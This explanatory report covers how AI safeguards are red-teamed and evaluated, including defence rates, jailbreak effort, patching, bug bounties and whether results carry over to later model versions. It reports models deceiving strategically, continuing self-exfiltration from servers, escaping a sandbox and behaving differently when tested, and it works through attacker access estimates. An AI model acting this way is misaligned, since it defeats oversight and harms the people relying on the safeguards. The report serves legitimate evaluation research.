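The platform *ACEA* connects an attacking program and a defending program to a shared model. The defence can block a prompt, rewrite it or alter the model's reply. For each exchange, the platform records whether the defence stopped the attack, the model refused on its own, or the attack succeeded. It then calculates a defence rate, which is the share of exchanges in which the attacker obtained nothing, and an attributed defence rate, which counts only those in which the defence blocked or altered something.

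In one run of 30 exchanges, a deliberately minimal defence blocked nothing and the model refused all 30 attacks unaided, so the defence rate was 1.000 and the attributed rate was 0.000. A second run with a different model gave the same result. In a separate test, another defence blocked all six attacks it received, so both rates were 1.000.

The choice of model can matter more than the defence. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, attacks succeeded in none of 30 exchanges on one model and in 21 of 30 on another. A developer that replaced the second model with the first would see the success rate fall from 70% to zero and might wrongly credit the defence. The samples are small, and three runs of the weak defence on a third model gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. The platform had not recorded which model it used in each run, so the researchers later worked it out from request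 logs.

The attributed rate can still overstate a filter's effect, because the model might have refused many of the attacks that the filter blocked. *ACEA* can check this because the platform still sends blocked prompts to the model and grades the replies without delivering them.

Suppose that attackers send 1,000 prompts and the model alone would fail on 100 of them. A filter blocks 600 prompts, including 50 of those 100. Its attributed rate is at least 60%, but it prevented only 50 harmful replies. If the developers then retrain the model and leave the filter unchanged, the attack success rates might be:

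| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 5% |
| New model | 4% | 2% |

The whole system improved by 3 points. The filter still stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but its contribution fell from 5 points to 2 because fewer attacks succeed against the new model alone. Testers who want to separate the model's effect from the filter's need to attack all four combinations in the same period. Grading undelivered replies takes less work, but *ACEA* gets no unfiltered result when a defence rewrites the prompt, because the model then sees only the new wording. Attackers who receive a refusal from the filter may also choose a different next step from attackers who see the model's reply.

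### How far repeated attack and retraining can go

Developers may hope that repeatedly finding a model's failures and training on them will eventually eliminate them. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines a mathematical version of this process. It covers classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, but the cycle is similar to the one in red teaming.

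Each cycle has three steps:

1. Developers train a model on the current mixture of data. It gets at most a share ε of that mixture wrong.
2. People find the cases that the model gets wrong in the whole population of interest.
3. The next mixture combines the original data with the errors found in every cycle so far, in equal parts.

After three cycles, the developers combine the three models by majority vote. The main positive result is that the vote's error is of order ε² if the original data resemble the whole population.

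The reason is easiest to see when the original data match the population exactly. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all cases. Those errors make up half of the second model's training mixture, and the second model is wrong on at most a share ε of that mixture, so it gets at most a share 2ε of the first model's errors wrong. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives limits of 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, that is 0.11%.

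Shirali and colleagues show that adding more cycles does not guarantee a substantial improvement. For any number of cycles from three upwards, they construct a case in which the error stays at or above ε²/8, however the developers weight the data and the votes. As the mixture takes in more sets of errors, each set has less influence, and a later model can again fail on cases that an earlier one had learned. A more complicated scheme repeats the three cycles three times and combines the results, reducing the error to order ε³.

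These results assume that a perfect classifier exists, that the testers find all of a model's errors, that data is unlimited, and that the population of cases stays the same. Real attackers miss failures and invent new kinds of attack. Developers also usually release their latest model rather than a majority vote of every model so far, so the guarantee of order ε² doesn't directly apply to red teaming.

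The limit is also a worst case, and some sequences of models could do better. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. They first removed every case that a reference model got wrong, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still levelled off above zero. On the images, runs that did well early tended to stay ahead, and more cycles did little to help the others.

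Wrong labels make the problem worse. If people label a share of the cases at random, and that share is larger than ε, those cases soon fill much of the training mixture, because no model can learn to get them right. In red teaming, a grader's false alarms could accumulate in the same way. Developers who train on every attack recorded as successful would spend more and more effort on responses that were never harmful, and the model might learn to refuse reasonable requests.

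Even if the newest attacks rarely succeed, the model may no longer resist older ones. In each cycle, testers need to run saved attackers from earlier cycles against the new version, and current attackers against both the old and new versions. Saved attackers can adapt to the new version, so they can find old weaknesses that have returned in a slightly different form, which replaying fixed prompts might miss.

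## How is a system tested while it is being patched?

Freezing the tested version makes the attack success rate easier to interpret, but it can leave out the protection that patching provides. If the developer patches the live system every day, an attacker who gets past the safeguards may lose that access by the next day. A tester who breaks a frozen version can use the same attack until the test ends, so the test understates how well the live system resists misuse.

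Patching a system during a test makes the results volatile, because the success rate averages over several versions and depends on when testers find each attack. If the developer patches the system every midnight, an attack found at 1 a.m. works for 23 hours, but one found at 11 p.m. works for only one hour. When only a few attacks succeed, lucky timing can decide the result.

Testers can instead measure how much effort it takes to keep getting past the safeguards. Repairs add to this effort, so the measure remains meaningful while the system is changing. It also shows differences between systems that all fail eventually, which a pass-or-fail test would miss. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak,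 one that works across many forbidden requests, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could turn measurements of effort into an estimate of risk. The developer, the assistant and the numbers in the example are all hypothetical. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that the assistant will not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set threshold. The argument covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

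The assistant has refusal training, filters on requests and responses, and identity checks that make it hard to open a new account after a ban. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains both the model and the filters on jailbreaks that have been reported, posted online or detected by the filters.

In the main evaluation, experts write a set of harmful requests covering the steps a misuser would need help with. Testers then try to get the assistant to fulfill these requests despite its safeguards. They can word the requests however they like, start with the easiest and submit answers for grading every five minutes. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. The developer then combines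 these effort curves and extrapolates them.

Repeated account bans leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make their results vary more, so the main evaluation leaves bans out. The developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to avoid detection. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't try. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to develop, and an attacker would lose two accounts in the process and need 10 hours to replace each, the total time is 60 hours.

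Daily patches may limit a tester less than they limit a real misuser. A misuser may benefit from only a few answers a day, because acting on them takes the rest of the day. A tester has all the requests ready and could fulfil them before the next patch. In the test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled a set number of requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues set the number at three, which they suppose is the most a novice could use in a day.

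If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer has few chances to see how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited variants of each jailbreak and giving each variant to a different tester. This shows how patching would perform in several similar situations, but it provides no new evidence of how long it took to find the original jailbreak.

### What a repair costs the attacker

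Suppose an attacker takes 40 hours to find a way past the safeguards, and the developer fixes the flaw 24 hours later. The attacker then starts again. If this cycle repeats, the attacker has access for 24 of every 64 hours, or about 38% of the time.

Suppose the attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, that would take 20 days. With repairs, each 40-hour search yields only three answers, so the attacker needs 20 searches.

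| System | Hours spent searching | Time to get 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 days |
| Safeguards, no repairs | 40 | about 22 days |
| Safeguards, each fault repaired after 24 hours | 800 | about 53 days |

A test on a frozen version would measure the delay in the second row, about two days, whereas the delay in real use would be 33 days.

These figures hold only if the attacker searches around the clock, stops searching while an attack works, and takes just as long to find the next fault. At eight hours a day, 40 hours of searching would take five days, and the attacker would have access only 17% of the time. The figures also depend on the developer noticing the fault at once. If the developer took a week to notice it and another 24 hours to repair it, an attacker searching around the clock would have access 83% of the time.

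The next fault may also be much easier to find than the first. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that one of them helped find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one of these may leave the rest working. But they also say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples, so one repair could fix many faults.

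An attacker who stockpiles faults can get a long period of unbroken access. Ten faults would take 400 hours to find, but using them one after another would give the attacker ten days of access. The attacker would still have access 38% of the time overall, but some kinds of harm may depend on continuous access. The attacker would lose part of the stockpile if one repair closed several of the faults.

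Sharing makes a bigger difference. Suppose five attackers search independently without stopping, each finds a fault every 40 hours on average, and they share every one immediately. If the finds come at random times, the share of time with at least one working fault is

1 − e^(−5 × 24/40),

or about 95%. For one attacker who keeps searching while an attack works, the figure is 45%. Sharing has a cost for attackers, because the developer may see the jailbreak too and repair it sooner.

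### From effort to risk

The developer feeds the effort curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this for a world with the protected assistant and for one without any assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

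Safeguards change the model by delaying success. If a misuser can use Q answers a day and spends E(r) days evading safeguards to get r answers, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In the example, an attacker needs 53 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would give after 20. How much harm this delay prevents depends on how long people keep trying. Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, 10 of them would continue for 20 days and 2 for 53 days, and one in ten of those who obtain all 60 answers succeeds. That gives one success a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.9 a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

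Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that misusers ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose values that overstate the risk.

### When the estimate holds

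The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in real use. Clymer and colleagues' extra patch after three answers meets this condition only if misusers can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If they could use 30, the test would close each fault too early and overstate the protection. The developer also learns of every success in the test, because testers submit them for grading, whereas real attackers keep theirs secret. A cautious test would therefore patch only the faults that the developer's usual detection would have caught.

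The developer must not train on the testers' attacks except through the patching that also happens in real use. Otherwise the safeguards may become better at stopping these testers than at stopping anyone else, the same problem that arises when developers retrain between rounds. For a similar reason, the people building the safeguards should not see the list of harmful requests.

Testers must also be at least as able and motivated as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards. The contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for demonstrating more risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. They own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer a successful launch to a damaging result. Participants in a bounty programme are paid only for fulfilling requests. Both groups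 can use other AI models, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The resulting estimate applies to novices, but expert attackers with more money might need much less time.

Finally, the forecast must cover the time the developer needs to respond. Patching handles individual faults, but a more serious weakness may require new safeguards or restrictions on access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, risk took three months to cross the threshold because misusers need time to use the assistant's answers. A response within a month was therefore soon enough in their example.

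That reasoning fails if attackers can cause serious harm quickly, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI expects that a severe biological attack would require repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single harmful answer. Cyberattacks may need less time. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. A fault left unpatched for 24 hours would give an attacker enough time to do the same.

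### Tests on real systems under repair

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025 while OpenAI was patching them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, enforcement and filter training.

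By the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, much as Clymer and colleagues recommend for a main evaluation. OpenAI argues that a real attacker who raised so many flags would probably have lost access, but it does not estimate how much time a ban would have added.

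Repairs don't always make the next jailbreak much harder to find. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Unlike outsiders, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the filters' decisions in real time, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak.

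OpenAI also had four private organisations test GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and changed the safeguards during that time in response to their findings. Many of these testers had worked on earlier launches and built up their techniques over the years. If they take longer to break each new version despite this experience, the safeguards have probably improved.

A fall in one attack's success rate is weaker evidence. OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks before additional repairs and on none afterwards. The drop shows that the repairs stopped that attack, but it has the same limits as any replay. For the next model, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a rerun of earlier jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks.

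If a developer patches a system at the end of a test, the final version may go untested. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked. If each new jailbreak also took six hours to develop and then worked for 24 hours before OpenAI fixed it, an attacker as skilled as UK AISI would have access 80% of the time.

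To interpret such a test, the testers need a log of when each search began and ended, which patch was in force during each attempt, when the developer learned of each success and when the resulting patch took effect. The log should include failed searches, because omitting them would make the safeguards seem easier to evade. The testers also need to try variants of each jailbreak after it is patched. With this information, they can tell whether an attacker lost access because new faults became harder to find or because the developer patched them faster.

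### Published principles and bug bounties

The method follows the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute calls measures that keep other safeguards effective "maintenance safeguards". Daily patching is one of these, so a test that switches it off doesn't examine part of the developer's plan. The five steps don't specify whether to freeze the tested system or how quickly to repair it. Clymer and colleagues specify both for their hypothetical developer.

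Companies can continue testing after release through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. Some cover one system for a limited time. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May 2025. Anthropic then moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. A short programme could use a frozen version, although Anthropic didn't promise in the announcement to keep the filters the same.

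Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants submit reports at any time and attack a copy that reflects the live model and filters of the company's latest system. This shows whether current safeguards can withstand current attacks. But because the copy changes with the live system, two reports a month apart may concern different systems.

In its biosafety bug bounties, OpenAI specifies the model to be tested but not the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only GPT-5, while the company was still strengthening that model's safeguards. A later programme ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026 and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI (2026) then made the programme permanent and limited it to GPT-5.6 after 27 July.

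Neither Anthropic's current rules nor OpenAI's announcement of its permanent programme sets a deadline for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on reports. They want an independent organisation to publish the time to repair for each model. Outsiders can seldom work out how long repairs take, because Anthropic's confidentiality rules cover even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. OpenAI has published one repair time, for two faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed within one business day.

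Anthropic's more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 lets researchers publish their findings after agreeing on the timing. Anthropic warns that the filters may change as it learns from their use. Its draft severity scale considers how easily attackers could discover a jailbreak and allows a higher rating if the repair will take a long time, since both affect how much access an attacker would have.

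Bounties also depend on people being able to report what they find. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for disclosing faults. A vendor without such a channel has to rely more on its own monitoring and may take longer to learn about a jailbreak that others already use.

How a bounty programme pays participants affects what it measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all five test questions answered with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. Paying the first finder discourages participants from stockpiling jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how long the search took or how many people failed. To produce effort curves, organisers would also need to record how long unsuccessful participants spent.

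### The cost and the small number of testers

Measuring the effort needed to find a fault takes many hours of testing because testers have to find many faults. Suppose the average search takes 40 hours and search times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. After ten finds, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 23 to 83 hours. If the developer repairs each fault after 24 hours, an attacker could have access between 22% and 51% of the time. With 100 finds, the interval for the average search would narrow to between 33 and 49 hours, but the testers would need about 4,000 hours. In an early bounty described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total attacking a prototype.

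Clymer and colleagues reduce the cost of testing by reusing each jailbreak in several variants and by measuring the burden of bans only once for each set of identity checks. If evading the safeguards clearly takes misusers more time than the assistant would save them, experts may be able to judge the risk without a precise estimate from an uplift model. An expensive test is most justified when the result is close to the threshold.

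A few testers may also miss what thousands of users will find. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge. Only four teams passed all eight levels, and only one of them used a fully universal jailbreak. A smaller test could easily have missed that team.

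Users may find many jailbreaks after release even if a long test found none. If testers found none in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, users who spent 100,000 hours trying would find about 100, even if they were no more skilled than the testers. If users shared their jailbreaks, the time until someone published the first one would matter much more than the time a typical person needs to find one.

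Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test after release and letting the testers look for jailbreaks that other people have shared or put up for sale. A published jailbreak lowers the measured effort, which can alert the developer before many people have misused it. Their simulation of a complete failure also shows how much time the developer would have to respond if the testers had missed something. But continued testing works only if the testers find out about new jailbreaks soon after attackers do. If a small group kept a jailbreak secret and the filters didn't detect it, the effort curves would stay the same while the risk increased.

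## Does a result carry over to the released model and its later updates?

Few people use the exact system that a red team attacked. Outside testers often receive a model while the developer is still training it, and after release the developer keeps changing the model, its filters and its settings. To apply a result to another version, testers need evidence that both versions respond to attacks the same way.

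### Tests on an early snapshot

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a case where that evidence was incomplete. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot (a saved state of the model from partway through its development). Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations where it could deceive people or sabotage their work to reach a goal. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic.

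Anthropic blamed most of this on the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic worked on this fault later in training, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the released model. It relied mainly on its own tests, including similar scenarios in an automated audit, and concluded that the released model behaved roughly like other models already in use.

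The conclusion may well be right, because Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in the early snapshot as Apollo had, so its own methods could detect the problem. If it had tested only the final model, a good result might just have meant that its scenarios were easier than Apollo's. But the argument also depends on the fix having improved the results of both sets of tests equally.

Suppose outside testers make a snapshot fail in 40% of their scenarios. In the developer's own scenarios, the snapshot fails 30% of the time and the final model 3%, a tenfold improvement. The same improvement would reduce the outside failure rate to 4%. But suppose 10 of the 40 percentage points came from a second fault, which the developer's scenarios don't trigger and the fix didn't correct. The final model would then fail in 13% of the outside scenarios, and the developer's figures would be the same.

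The Opus 4 card also shows that some faults disappear before release while others remain. When asked about their goals, early snapshots gave answers ranging from silly to malicious, while the final model usually named harmless goals. But if the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this so late that the behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

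### Outside tests in 2026

Outside testers still often work on a different system from the one the public gets. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public version has. The model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours. Testing without guardrails makes sense for measuring what the model can do, because refusals would hide some of its ability. But the result doesn't show how hard it would be for the public to get the same help. CSET suggests that red teams testing guardrails should perhaps always attack an unguarded version too, which would give separate results for the model and the product.

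Sometimes an outside group tests one version but not the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. An outside finding about such actions in Mythos 5 could therefore overstate the problem in Mythos 5.1.

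A finding about honesty might err in the opposite direction. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, so results from those models could make it look more honest than it is. An update can improve one property and damage another, so testers have to recheck each finding separately. Anthropic had external partners test Mythos 5.1, and one saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) to read files outside.

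A good red-team result can go out of date within months. In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model so far, based on its jailbreak tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eleven weeks later. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Anyone who applied the September result to the new models before that adjustment would have overestimated their safety.

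GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, results may not carry over to ordinary use even when the weights, filters and settings are identical. Rerunning the test on the released version won't solve this problem, but more realistic tests may help. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks resemble real work more closely than invented scenarios do, although OpenAI's employees may use the tool differently from the public.

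A new product can open new routes of attack even if the model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. An agent that runs all the time may have more tools and read more untrusted material than a chatbot. A red-team result for Astra in a chat window wouldn't cover those routes.

### Evidence that links two versions

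The tested and released versions are the same target if the hashes of their weights match and they use the same prompts, filters, settings and tools. Outsiders usually can't check this, so the developer has to record the configuration at the time of the test and confirm that it released the same one.

If the versions differ, the best evidence comes from the same testers repeating their tests on the final model. They should also keep access to the snapshot so that they can attack both versions in the same period. If they have time for only part of the original test, they can rerun a random sample of scenarios to estimate the new failure rate. They can also rerun every scenario that the snapshot failed, to check whether the known faults persist. They need to report the two sets separately, because including scenarios chosen for past failures would distort the rate.

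Finding no significant difference between the tested snapshot and the released version doesn't show that they are equally robust. If testers make 100 independent attempts on each and succeed five times on both, the released version's true attack success rate could still be about 5 percentage points higher than the snapshot's.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by starting from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, then checking whether the data rule that out. If both versions have a true success rate p and the margin is m, the number of attempts needed on each version is roughly

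n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

for a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a version that is worse by exactly m, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally robust. At a success rate of 5%, ruling out an increase of 2 points takes about 1,470 attempts on each version. A margin of 5 points needs only about 235, but it would allow the success rate to double.

If outside testers can't return before release, they can give the developer their scenarios and grading instructions, so that the developer can run the same tests on the snapshot and the final model. This is weaker evidence than a retest by the outside testers, partly because the developer may already have used the scenarios in training. Outside testers can guard against this by withholding some scenarios until the developer has finished training. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has an appendix on how early alignment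 evaluations influenced training, and a section on how its analysis applies to newer models.

A record of everything that changed after the snapshot also helps. If the developer only shortened the system prompt, testers can concentrate on attacks that the removed text might have stopped. If the developer trained the model for several more weeks, almost any behaviour could have changed, and testers have little reason to trust the earlier rates.

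### What happened to four models in a year

The best direct evidence on how long a result lasts after release comes from a fairness audit by Facchini, in which language models acted as venture capital investors. Each model received a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university, so any systematic difference in the decisions showed a preference for certain founders.

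For each combination of model and pitch, Facchini tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each, or 5,400 requests. The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, exactly a year later, covered six, and the third, in October 2026, tested six models on six pitches each. The three waves totaled 248,400 requests.

This design avoids several problems that make red-team results hard to compare. There were no attackers who could improve with practice. A fixed program read each decision, with a fixed rule for the 251 badly formatted answers, so no grader had to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The prompts in the first two waves were identical byte for byte. If the same model gave different results a year later, the most likely causes are chance and changes on the provider's side.

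Only one of the four original models was still available through the same route when Facchini returned.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What had happened by the second wave |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dated snapshot | OpenAI still offered it under the same name |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google had shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral had retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI had removed it from the service that Facchini used |

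In both years, GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to those from less prestigious universities. The average gap fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared, and penalties for attending a Chinese or British university shrank.

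The evidence that the overall pattern had changed is stronger than the evidence for any one of these changes. A joint test of nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005. The fall in the elite-university premium was statistically significant when Facchini treated each request as a separate observation. But the requests used only 36 founder names, and answers about the same name tend to be similar. When Facchini allowed for this and corrected for multiple testing, none of the nine individual changes was significant.

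Chance also looks unlikely to explain the whole pattern because GPT-4.1 was stable over a shorter period. When Facchini tested it again five weeks after the second wave, the elite-university premium was 0.38, almost unchanged. But the study retested each model only once at this interval, so it can't show how much a model normally varies between runs.

The study provides little evidence about which effects stayed the same. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a change larger than a set size in either direction, ruled out changes larger than 0.20 standard deviations for five of the nine effects. They couldn't rule out changes larger than 0.10 standard deviations for any of the nine.

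### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change after an audit. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider removes the model, replaces it or redirects requests for it to another model.

In a documented case of version drift, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. The new filter makes the redeployed model a new target for a red team. In a case of product drift, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. The old name continued to work, and Google announced the switch in a changelog.

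Evaluators can't tell from outputs alone which kind of drift has occurred. Facchini interprets the change in GPT-4.1 as version drift but can't rule out that OpenAI replaced the model behind the name. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, even though the model name in each response stayed the same. Facchini found no documented cause and can't say whether the model changed or its results just varied between runs.

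When a newer model replaces an older one, the same bias can appear in a different part of the model's decisions. The older DeepSeek model invested in elite founders 7 percentage points more often than in others, and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more on average than the other founders it funded. In its successor, the gap in how often it invested grew to 33 points, while the gap in the amount fell to €9,403. An auditor who measured only the amount given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds.

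The same thing could happen in a red-team evaluation. If the grader reads only an agent's final answer, an update that makes the agent write careful refusals while still taking harmful actions would seem to improve safety. Testers who reuse an old measure on a new version therefore need to check whether the failures have moved to behavior the measure doesn't cover.

### When a result expires

Facchini uses these findings to develop a theory of when audit evidence expires. In this theory, expiry depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A property of the whole class will probably survive an update, but a measurement of it in one model may no longer be accurate. If a provider controls the updates, the customer who relies on the measurement may never learn that it is out of date.

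The preference for elite founders fits this theory. It appeared in all 16 model runs that used the original pitch, across five providers, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The third wave also tested five other kinds of startup. The preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim that skilled attackers can eventually break current language models applies to these models as a class. It will probably still hold after the next release, since UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A claim that 5% of attempts succeed is about one version, so it needs new evidence after an update. Attack success rates may also go out of date faster than the biases in Facchini's study, because developers train models to resist attacks and attackers look for ways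 around the new defences.

Customers may get little warning of an update. Facchini coded 43 passages from the policies, contracts and documentation of the five providers and Together AI. The stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months, but each gave about three for the model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

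None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about fixed versions in its documentation, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. A provider could therefore keep the promise and still invalidate a red-team result by changing any of these.

The study's software did not record which model answered in the first wave. Billing records support the identity of three of the models, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so identifying it depends on the code that made the requests. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini measured the old model in 2025 and its successor in 2026, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of replacing the model from the effects of other changes during the year.

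Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two waves, so those data can't test it independently. One person coded the provider documents with the help of a language model, and enterprise contracts may differ from the public terms. The study covers only one task. It shows that a measured result can go out of date within a year but doesn't show how quickly attack success rates change.

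### What triggers a retest

Facchini recommends that organisations repeat an audit whenever they see a withdrawal notice, a redirect or a changed system fingerprint. Current rules base the timing of repeat evaluations on a mixture of dates, releases, substantial changes and gains in capability.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools. California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models. The RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies also have their own rules, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

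| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Who decides whether the trigger applies |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A date: a bias audit counts for up to a year | The law sets the interval |
| SB 315 | A date: independent audits every year from 2028 | The law sets the interval |
| SB 53 | The release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer, using criteria it has to publish |
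| EU code of practice | A release, a material change or a serious incident; also every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | The developer first, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance that a new or updated model reaches a capability threshold | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | A large gain in capability since the last full assessment | Anthropic |

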